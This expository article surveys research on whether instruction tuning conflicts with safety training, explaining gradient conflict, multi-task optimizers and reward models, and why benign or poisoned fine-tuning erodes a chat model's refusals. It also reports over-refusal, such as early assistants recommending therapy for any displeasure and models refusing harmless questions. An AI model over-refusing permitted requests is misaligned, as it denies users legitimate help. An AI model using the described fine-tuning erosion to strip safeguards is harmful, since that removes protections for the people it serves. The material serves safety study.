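# Whether safety training and instruction tuning conflict, and whether later tuning overwrites safety

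## The hypothesis and the training stages it concerns

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer requests in conversation. Its developers train it to do what users ask, but also to decline, or handle with care, requests that would cause harm if fulfilled. When someone trains a finished chat model further on harmless data, such as school arithmetic or film reviews labelled by sentiment, the model often starts to answer harmful requests that it used to decline.

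According to a common explanation, helpfulness and safety are competing tasks that share one set of weights, so training for helpfulness undoes training for safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the dominant explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, but dispute it. The explanation combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how developers make a chat model.

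### How developers make a chat model

A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data and intermediate models from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training, and all the training that turned the result into an assistant took the remaining nine.

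Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. It may answer a question if an answer is a likely continuation, and it has not been systematically trained to refuse requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the smaller Olmo 3 base model harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set and judged 39.0% of its answers unsafe.

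The next stage is instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that later developers adapted. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. For preference training, the contractors ranked several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the instruction-tuned model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Many developers now use direct preference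 optimization (DPO) at this stage. DPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model (*Large Language Models*, 2026).

Safety training teaches the model to decline or safely handle harmful requests. In Olmo 3, it is part of instruction tuning and DPO rather than a separate stage. Safety datasets supply about 110,000 of the 2.15 million instruction-tuning prompts, or one in twenty, and about one in ten of the DPO prompts. The final reinforcement-learning stage covers mathematics, coding, precise instruction following and general chat, and has no safety category. Safety data also needs to include harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) notes that, without them, its safety data would pair short requests almost only with refusals, and a model could learn from it to refuse short requests.

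Latif and colleagues found that the share of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 3.0% after supervised training and was 3.9% in the finished Olmo 3 Instruct model. On AILuminate, the share was 35.4% before supervised training, 4.8% after it, and 9.8% in the finished model. Some safety can therefore erode during a developer's own training, before any customer receives the model. A lack of safety data does not fully explain this erosion, because the unsafe share rose during DPO, which included safety prompts, and on SORRY-Bench it fell again during reinforcement learning.

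The last stage is fine-tuning by a customer or an outside developer who wants the model to do one job well. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a commercial version, in which the customer supplies examples of correct responses and gets back a customized model. OpenAI is closing that service, and existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The problem will remain after the service closes, since anyone can download a model with open weights and train it. Researchers call fine-tuning benign if the data contain no harmful content, and call the data poisoned if a few harmful examples are mixed in, by accident or on purpose.

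### Loss, gradients and LoRA

All these stages change the model's weights in the same way, by reducing a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model does on some set of examples. In supervised training, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer, averaged over the dataset. A target with probability 1 has a loss of 0, one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The gradient has one entry per weight, which measures how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its entry, which lowers the loss on those examples.

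The gradient at each training step is computed only from the examples used in that step. When a customer fine-tunes a model on arithmetic problems, the gradient therefore doesn't account for how the update changes the model's answer to a request for help with a poison.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. On GPT-3, the method reduced the storage needed for the result of a fine-tuning run from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Thinking Machines' *LoRA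 Without Regret* found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind when the data exceed what the added matrices can hold.

Many of the experiments on safety erosion use LoRA, which freezes the original weights W and trains a low-rank update BA that is added to them. Freezing W does not guarantee that refusals survive, because the model's output depends on the sum W + BA, and even a small BA can change how the model responds to a harmful request. The low rank also limits the directions in which the weights can move, which matters for explaining how one training run disturbs another.

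### Four claims in one hypothesis

In the version that Guo and colleagues set out to refute, some fine-tuning examples carry gradients that conflict with the directions in weight space on which safety depends, so that "utility updates overwrite safety updates". Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, defend a relative of this view for poisoned data, and propose to remove the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient. Spelled out, the hypothesis contains four claims:

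1. Helpfulness and safety call for different answers to the same request.
2. The gradients of the two losses oppose each other, so that a small step that lowers one loss raises the other.
3. The total weight changes that the two kinds of training produce interfere when one model has to carry both.
4. Later fine-tuning removes safety because of that opposition.

None of these follows automatically from another. The two objectives can conflict over an answer only when both apply to the request, and most requests are for recipes, summaries and code, which raise no safety concern. A model that writes a sonnet when asked and refuses to help make a nerve agent satisfies both objectives. For requests nearer the border, researchers can measure the conflict because some datasets label helpfulness and harmlessness separately. BeaverTails, which *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026)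 uses, compares two responses to the same sensitive prompt on each criterion, so a researcher can count how often the two labels favor different responses.

Gradients from safety training and instruction tuning can oppose each other even when both datasets agree on the right answers. Suppose that early in safety training the quickest way to produce refusals is to make "I can't" a more likely opening for every request. Instruction examples will then make that opening less likely again. This opposition fades once the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes to the current weights. Each kind of training changes the weights over perhaps thousands of steps, and because a network is not linear, two total changes that looked compatible at the outset may interfere with each other when combined.

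The causal claim is the hardest to establish. Even if gradients were opposed in a run where the model lost its refusals, the opposition may not have caused the loss. If opposition were the cause, fine-tuning on data chosen to exclude opposing examples should leave safety intact. Guo and colleagues tested this prediction and found that it failed.

### Conflict and forgetting

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using one word for both conflict and forgetting. Two tasks conflict when both are present in training and no setting of the weights fully satisfies both. Forgetting happens when one task is absent from training and the model's skill at it declines as the model learns something else.

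A conflict arises if the instruction data contain a step-by-step answer to a borderline request, such as how to pick a lock, and the safety data contain a refusal of the same request. Let p be the probability that the model answers and 1 − p the probability that it refuses. The helpfulness loss is −log p and the safety loss is −log(1 − p), so raising p always lowers the first and raises the second. A model trained equally on both settles at p = 0.5, where each loss is 0.69. A larger network or more examples of the same kind would not resolve the conflict, so someone has to decide which response is right.

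A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates forgetting. Safety requires a = 1, and its loss is (a − 1)². The customer's task requires a + b = 3, and its loss is (a + b − 3)². The tasks are compatible, because a = 1, b = 2 satisfies both perfectly. Safety training has left the model at a = 1, b = 0. If the model is then trained on the customer's data alone, both weights rise by the same amount, because the customer's loss has the same slope in each, and training stops at a = 2, b = 1. This solves the customer's task but raises the safety loss from 0 to 1. If the data had also included safety examples, training would have ended at a = 1, b = 2.

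The safety loss starts at its minimum here, where its gradient is zero, so it doesn't oppose the customer's gradient at the first step. Once a has risen above 1, the safety loss has a gradient that would push a back down, so the two gradients are opposed. This opposition results from the drift and disappears at the joint solution. Opposed gradients halfway through a fine-tuning run are therefore weak evidence that the tasks conflict.

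Forgetting can occur even if the two gradients never oppose each other. Suppose the customer's task depends only on b, so the two gradients involve different weights, and training includes weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a decay of 1% per step, a falls from 1 to 0.37 in a hundred steps, and safety declines with it.

Research on the problem divides along the same line. Yi and colleagues keep both tasks in training and look for weights that do well on both a customer loss and a safety loss. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety as the first task in a sequence and the customer's data as the second. They attribute the damage to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill when it trains on new data without the old. They acknowledge that poisoned data also add examples that contradict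 what the model learned before. This seems the right place to draw the boundary between forgetting and conflict, because a compliant answer to a harmful request contradicts a refusal, while an arithmetic problem does not.

Training order is weak evidence of whether later tuning makes a model forget its safety training or conflicts with it. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a two-task experiment by Ung and colleagues in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. Forgetting or conflict could explain this result, since both would favor the task trained last. Replay, which mixes earlier data into later training, distinguishes them better. If a modest amount of safety data restores refusals without hurting performance on the customer's task, the model had forgotten safety behavior compatible with that task. If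 every mixture makes either safety or task performance worse, the case for conflict is stronger.

### What a test has to measure

Researchers usually measure safety by the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe answer. Another language model nearly always judges which answers are unsafe. Papers call this rate the attack success rate or harmful score. A low rate is easy to achieve on its own, because a model that refuses every request scores zero.

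*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) shows how measuring only harmfulness can mislead. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a varying number of safety examples. On a scale from 0 to 4, average harmfulness fell from 2.37 with no safety examples to 0.57 with 1,000 drawn at random, and it fell with every increase in between. But too many safety examples also made the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. The researchers tested for this with questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program.

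Those two measures miss a model so damaged that it produces gibberish, because it gives no harmful help and refuses nothing. Only a test of general ability, such as mathematics, coding or the customer's own task, will detect the damage. The table gives the expected scores for some deliberately bad models.

| Hypothetical model | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
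| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | None |
| Refuses whatever sounds dangerous | Near 0% | High | Normal |
| Produces gibberish | 0% | 0% | None |
| Answers everything | Near 100% | 0% | Normal |

Safety training can also reduce a model's general abilities. GPT-3's reading-comprehension and translation scores fell during preference training, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing pretraining text back in. Such losses are not necessarily specific to safety training. When the Olmo 3 developers tested data mixtures on an earlier model, adding safety examples cut a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0, and adding instruction-following examples cut it to 14.6.

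Harmful-response rates also depend on how answers are scored. Latif and colleagues do not count a missing answer as a successful refusal, and they judge a model's visible reasoning separately from its final answer, since a model can work out the harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse. They also warn that rates from different judges are not interchangeable. Results for Olmo 3 support this, since its developers' own safety score rose slightly during DPO, from 89.5 to 89.9, while Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers at that stage. It is safest to compare harmful-response rates within one study, between models given the same requests and scored by the same judge.

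## How multi-task learning defines and measures conflict

Harmful-response rates measure a model's behavior after training, but the claim about opposing gradients concerns the training steps. The tools for testing that claim come from multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once. Researchers developed most of these tools on image recognition and simulated robots, before chat models existed.

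### Gradient conflict

The cosine of the angle between two gradients compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It equals the dot product g₁·g₂, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative.

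A training step subtracts a small multiple of an update vector from the weights. The step lowers a loss if that loss's gradient has a positive dot product with the update vector. So if the cosine between two tasks' gradients is negative, a step that follows only one task's gradient raises the other task's loss. Joint training follows the sum of the gradients, and a step along the sum can lower both losses even when the gradients conflict.

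Suppose a model has two weights, and the two tasks' gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1 and their cosine is −0.6. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), whose dot product with each gradient is 0.4, so a small step against the sum lowers both losses equally fast. If g₂ is three times as long, (−1.8, 2.4), the cosine is still −0.6, but the sum becomes (−0.8, 2.4). Its dot product with g₁ is −0.8, so the step raises the first loss.

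In general, when the cosine is negative, a small step using the plain sum raises the first loss only if g₂ is more than 1/|cosine| times as long as g₁. That threshold is about 1.7 at a cosine of −0.6 and 10 at −0.1. If the gradients are equally long, such a step never raises the first loss, however negative the cosine.

Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own". They expect harm when conflict coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with high curvature, a combination they call the "tragic triad". Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Where it is high, a gradient is accurate only over a very short distance, so a step of ordinary size helps the task with the larger gradient less, and hurts the other task more, than expected from the gradients.

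### Pareto optimality and scalarization

The cosine describes a single step, but whether two tasks conflict overall depends on how well one model can do on both. A setting of the weights is Pareto optimal if no other setting lowers one loss without raising another, and the losses at all such settings form the Pareto front. In the toy model of forgetting above, a = 1 and b = 2 bring both losses to zero, so the front is a single point. In the lock-picking example, where one dataset contains an answer to a request and the other contains a refusal, every probability of answering between 0 and 1 is Pareto optimal, because any change lowers one loss and raises the other.

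Scalarization means training on a fixed weighted sum of the losses. In the lock-picking example, if helpfulness gets weight w and safety gets 1 − w, training settles at an answering probability of exactly w, so the choice of weights determines how often the model answers.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that any minimum of a weighted sum of task losses is Pareto optimal if the weights are positive. If the losses are also convex, meaning bowl-shaped, each point on the Pareto front minimizes the sum for some choice of weights. In their translation experiments, they set the weights through sampling, so a task with weight 0.3 supplies 30% of the examples. By that standard, the Olmo 3 developers were scalarizing when they mixed safety prompts into their instruction-tuning data.

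The cosine between two tasks' gradients is a poor guide to the shape of the Pareto front. In the toy model, it is −0.71 halfway through the customer's fine-tuning, even though the tasks are compatible. Where the unweighted sum of two losses is at its minimum, the two gradients cancel. Unless both are zero, their cosine is then −1, which indicates maximum conflict even though the model has reached the best compromise.

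### PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad

Yu and colleagues proposed to edit the gradients at every step. Their method is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". With two tasks it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each task's loss separately.
2. Compute their cosine. If it is zero or positive, leave both gradients alone.
3. If it is negative, subtract from each gradient its component along the other. The first becomes g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂, where |g₂| is the length of g₂, and the second changes in the same way, using the original g₁.
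4. Add the results and pass the sum to the ordinary optimizer.

With more than two tasks, PCGrad repeats the third step for each gradient against all the others in random order. In the example with unequal lengths, g₁ becomes (0.64, 0.48) and g₂ becomes (0, 2.4). Their sum, (0.64, 2.88), lowers both losses, whereas the plain sum raised one. With equal lengths, PCGrad gives (0.64, 1.28), which has the same direction as the plain sum but is 60% longer.

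Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the summed loss or at a point where the cosine between the gradients is −1. The second outcome matters when the data disagree about the right answer, as in the lock-picking example. There the gradients point in exactly opposite directions at every probability, so both projections are zero and PCGrad leaves the probability unchanged. Yu and colleagues expect the noise in small batches to prevent a cosine of exactly −1 in practice, but projection still cannot determine whether the model should answer or refuse.

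The older multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) follows the shortest weighted average of the task gradients. If that average is not zero, a small step along it lowers every loss. In the unequal example, it is about (0.42, 0.49), which lowers both losses at the same rate. If the shortest average is zero, no small step lowers all the losses, and MGDA stops.

MGDA favors tasks with small gradients because it uses the shortest weighted average of the task gradients, and this can make it stall. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) demonstrates this on a two-parameter problem in which one setting is best for both tasks. Plain MGDA stalled before reaching that setting because one task's gradient almost vanished as its loss neared its minimum, and MGDA then gave that task nearly all the weight.

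*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CAGrad, which stays closer to ordinary training. It starts from the average gradient and searches within a radius of c times that gradient's length for the update that maximizes the smallest improvement on any task. Setting c to 0 gives ordinary training, and a very large c gives MGDA. Liu and colleagues prove that for c below 1, CAGrad converges to a point where the average loss is stationary. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at different trade-offs between tasks depending on where training began.

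Safety researchers have since adapted all three methods: SafeGrad projects only the customer's gradient, GAPO builds on MGDA, and RACO on CAGrad.

### Reading a cosine in high dimensions

A cosine of −0.01 would be negligible between two vectors in two dimensions, but language-model gradients have millions of entries. If one vector of length 1 lies along the first axis and another points in a random direction in n dimensions, their cosine is the second vector's first entry. The squares of that vector's n entries add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√n. For ten million weights that is about 0.0003, so −0.01 is some thirty times larger in magnitude than chance would produce.

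The cosine between gradients from two batches of the same task is a better baseline than the cosine between random vectors, because real gradients are not random draws. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026) used this baseline for Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates images. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the cosine between the two tasks averaged −0.0001 over 200 small batches. The cosine between batches of the same task averaged 0.040 for answering questions and 0.006 for generating images.

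The same-task cosines are low because each batch held a single preference pair, so noise swamps the task's average gradient. If the two tasks' average gradients were exactly opposite, noise of this size would shrink the measured cross-task cosine from −1 to about −0.015, which is −√(0.040 × 0.006), where 0.040 and 0.006 are the same-task cosines. The measured value of −0.0001 is much closer to zero, so the two tasks' average gradients are close to perpendicular.

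Some papers report only how often the cosine is negative, which can cause needless alarm. For the same pair of tasks, it was negative in 47.5% of batches, about what one would expect for unrelated tasks. A share near one half is therefore not evidence of conflict.

### Does removing conflict help?

Yu and colleagues ran the original PCGrad experiments on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A policy trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller benchmark and about 70% of the fifty in the larger one. A single policy trained in the ordinary way learned fewer than half of the tasks in either.

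Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reran this kind of comparison with better baselines. They compared the plain, equally weighted sum with PCGrad, MGDA and several related optimizers on three image benchmarks and Meta-World, and gave the plain sum standard protections against overfitting, such as early stopping. None of the other optimizers consistently beat it. They attribute the plain sum's weak Meta-World results in the earlier work to unnormalized rewards, which can differ greatly in scale between tasks. With normalization and a few other stabilizing measures, the plain sum matched PCGrad on the ten-task benchmark, and PCGrad's small lead on the fifty-task benchmark was not significant. A run on fifty tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. On CelebA, where the model predicts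 40 attributes of a face, PCGrad was roughly 35 times slower.

Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting the losses at each step. In the worked example, its update (0.64, 2.88) equals 2.8 g₁ + 1.2 g₂, which has the same direction as the scalarization update with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Any improvement from PCGrad may therefore come from the new weights, so comparing it only with equal weights can't show that conflict was the problem.

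Xin and colleagues compared multi-task optimizers with scalarization that used tuned weights. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% to find the best trade-offs scalarization could reach between the two languages. PCGrad, MGDA and three other optimizers all matched those trade-offs but did not improve on them, and in most runs the weights they implicitly assigned barely changed. Computing a separate gradient for each language slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using the same training time for a model with four times as many layers improved translation into both languages.

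Their results also suggest why earlier papers reported gains. Changing which three learning rates they tried shifted the best score 6 to 7 times as much as changing the random seed did. A new method can therefore appear much better than the baseline across several seeds only because the baseline was tuned on too coarse a grid of learning rates.

Throughout training on CelebA, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) counted the pairs of tasks whose gradients had a negative cosine, across several learning rates and model sizes. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, they report that models with very frequent conflict performed poorly, as in early training. Below that level, the count was only weakly related to performance, which is evidence against conflict being the main obstacle. The count also often rose towards the end of training while the loss kept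 falling. Some rise is expected, since the gradients have to cancel as the summed loss approaches its minimum. On two other datasets, the learning rate affected the count far more than the network's width did.

Royer and colleagues also compared average accuracy with fixed weights to average accuracy with special optimizers. In DomainNet, a model must recognize the same objects in six kinds of image, including photographs, sketches and paintings.

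| Training method | DomainNet, smaller model | CelebA, six-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 46.8% | 91.23% |
| Weights from an automatic search | 48.0% | 91.28% |
| PCGrad | 42.8% | 91.18% |
| CAGrad | 42.8% | 91.27% |

The DomainNet gap is large, but PCGrad and CAGrad were not designed for one task spread over several kinds of input. The differences on CelebA are too small to rank the methods.

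*Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) reports more conflict in larger vision models, though these do not necessarily perform worse. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) reports that conflict's effect on the training loss cannot alone explain how training on several tasks changes performance on each. But it also found that tasks with more conflict early in training had sharper curvature and higher Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's outputs respond to changes in its weights.

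### Where fixed weights fall short

Scalarization, which minimizes a weighted sum of the task losses, is known to miss some Pareto optimal solutions when the losses are not convex. For example, suppose a model has only three possible settings, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two tasks. The balanced setting is Pareto optimal because neither of the others beats it on both tasks. With weights that sum to 1, its weighted sum is always 0.6, while at least one of the other settings scores 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the balanced setting.

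Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that this happens in two-layer linear networks too narrow to fit all their tasks at once. They also trained a network with a single hidden unit to predict the forces at three joints of a robot arm, using 100,000 random weightings of the three tasks. The solutions clustered where the network did well on one or two joints and badly on the rest. MGDA found balanced solutions that none of the weightings had reached.

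The proof covers only the narrowest such networks and those one unit short of the number of tasks. A wide enough network can reach the best loss on every task at once, so the Pareto front is a single point, and minimizing the weighted sum of losses reaches it with any positive weights. Large language models are probably closer to this wide case for compatible tasks, such as arithmetic and refusing to help with a poison. But the guarantees for scalarization usually assume convexity or determinism, and *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) cautions that these assumptions do not transfer cleanly to aligning language models.

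### Tests on language models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the critics. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text. Cosines between the gradients for different languages seldom fell below −0.1, and those for different kinds of English text stayed mostly positive. PCGrad therefore had little conflict to remove and performed much like plain mixing. This is reassuring about pretraining, but every task was next-token prediction, and none involved refusing requests.

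In Janus-Pro, the problem was a difference in gradient size. Rao and Rachuri measured gradients 11 to 14 times larger for generating images than for answering questions, because an image takes 576 tokens and a typical answer takes 30 to 100. Preference training on questions alone raised the question-answering score by 0.26 on a six-point scale, but adding image generation with equal weights eliminated that gain. Giving questions a weight of about 0.93 left a gain of 0.01 to 0.04, while PCGrad produced none. The differences between the joint methods are too small to be conclusive, but they are consistent with the two tasks' gradients being nearly perpendicular, since PCGrad's projection barely changes such gradients.

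Vári-Kakas and colleagues report the most favorable result for a special optimizer. They trained Gemma 2, a 2.6-billion-parameter chat model, on separate preferences for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Their variant of MGDA, which accounts for how far each loss still has to fall, was the only method that significantly improved overall quality over the starting model, by 2.3 percentage points of net win rate. On helpfulness, though, it won 56.5% of comparisons, compared with 56.3% for equal weights. The experiment didn't test tuned weights or include preferences about harmlessness, so it doesn't show whether such methods help with refusals.

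Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, come closest to separating conflict from forgetting. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, logic and coding. Supervised training on all four mixed together raised every score, by 7.4% on average relative to the starting model. Supervised training on the tasks one after another lowered every score, by 23.1% on average, and accuracy on logic fell from 31% to 9%. Reinforcement learning on the tasks in sequence raised every score.

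The losses from supervised training in sequence look more like forgetting than the task conflict Zhu and colleagues describe. Training on the mixture instead produced a single set of weights that improved on the starting model in all four subjects.

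## Where helpfulness and harmlessness call for different answers

The four subjects that Zhu and colleagues trained on could not call for different answers, because a correct proof in mathematics is not a mistake in coding. But helpfulness and harmlessness can call for different answers when someone requests something dangerous, so the first claim in the hypothesis is true of some requests. It matters how common these requests are and whether another answer would satisfy both objectives.

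### How preference labels train a reward model

A preference label records which of two answers an annotator favored, and a reward model learns from these labels to score answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method, which uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. In this model, only the difference between the two scores matters. If the preferred answer scores d points more than the rejected one, the predicted probability of that preference is σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and the loss is −log σ(d). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two.

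*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organized, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is less harmful, so which one is labeled better depends on whether the annotator was asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

If both labels enter one dataset without being marked by objective, the pair's total loss is −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), where d is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. This loss is smallest at d = 0, where the scores are equal. If three quarters of the labels favor the refusal, the loss is smallest when the refusal scores log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher. The two labels' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and as in the lock-picking example, a larger network would not help.

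Helpfulness and harmlessness labels can conflict only when both are applied to the same pair of responses. If the helpfulness labels come from ordinary requests and the harmlessness labels from dangerous ones, a reward model can fit both by taking the request into account.

### The tension in early assistants

The best-known measurement of the tension is in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with writing, questions and plans, and chose the better of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer, which the researchers treated as the worse one in training. The researchers trained reward models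 on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other.

A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would be right half the time. A score well below that means a pattern the model learned from one dataset was wrong for the other. For instance, a model trained only on harmlessness data could learn to score evasive answers highly, and then do the same when someone wants help with an essay. This is a failure to generalize to requests missing from training, and it doesn't show that the two sets of labels contradict each other.

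Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did much better, and could give high scores both to helpful answers to ordinary requests and to polite refusals of harmful ones. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first classify the request and then score the answer accordingly. Larger models were less sensitive to how the two goals were weighted. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

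The chat models trained with these rewards had a different problem. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame their labeling method. Crowdworkers always picked the more harmful answer, so the data showed little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like. The models easily learned to say "I can't answer that" but had trouble learning anything better. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The researchers also proposed collecting the best possible replies from a "hostage negotiator" model, which would explain why a request was harmful and try to talk the user out of it.

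Other developers separated the objectives. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. But Meta also trained the helpfulness model on safety comparisons, and a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues had annotators label the same pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. Some of the noise in ordinary preference data may therefore come from people weighing the two objectives differently.

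Their training method, Safe RLHF, sets a limit on harm. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a cost model scores harmful answers above zero and safe ones below zero. Training maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a set limit. A multiplier on the cost rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. At any given moment, this is scalarization, since the two scores are combined into a weighted sum, but the weight changes during training.

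Three rounds of Safe RLHF cut Alpaca-7B's harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' own test set. Human ratings of helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model. Harmlessness ratings rose by 238 points, equivalent to winning about 80%. Both could rise because Alpaca-7B had no dedicated safety training and was far from the best available trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

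Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well as the adjustable weight. The only weights they tried between 0.5 and 5 were 1 and 2, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap. Training with a limit on average cost does not guarantee that the finished model will meet it. Chittepu and colleagues therefore test the model on held-out data and reject it unless the upper confidence bound on its average cost is at or below the limit.

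### Conflict inside reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) also used Bai and colleagues' data in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, the most detailed study of how the two objectives interact inside a reward model. They trained 54 reward models from SmolLM2 and GPT-2, two families of small language models. They trained three sizes from each family on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, with three random seeds for each combination. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters.

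To measure what joint training loses, they defined retention as the share of test items the mixed model gets right, among those that at least one of the two single-objective models gets right. Average retention was 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. It was much higher for generic helpfulness, at 0.93 to 0.96 on the easy and hard parts of AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test. Retention was also high for plain refusal, at 0.87 for offensive requests and 0.86 for the requests in the XSTest set that a model should refuse, but it was only 0.43 for a set of dangerous requests.

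These averages make the conflict look larger than it is, because retention compares one mixed model with two models that often give opposite answers. If one model always favored refusing and the other always favored answering, one or the other would be right on every item, even though neither could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Tanwar and Atanasova's accuracy figures show how close the real models come to this.

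| Test | Helpfulness data only | Harmlessness data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| AlpacaEval, hard part | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| LLMBar, misleading answers | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, the average of the two rows is about 52% for each single-objective model and 75% for the mixed model. Joint training therefore made refusals more accurate overall than training on either dataset alone. However, the drop on dangerous requests, from 95.8% to 41.6%, is a real loss.

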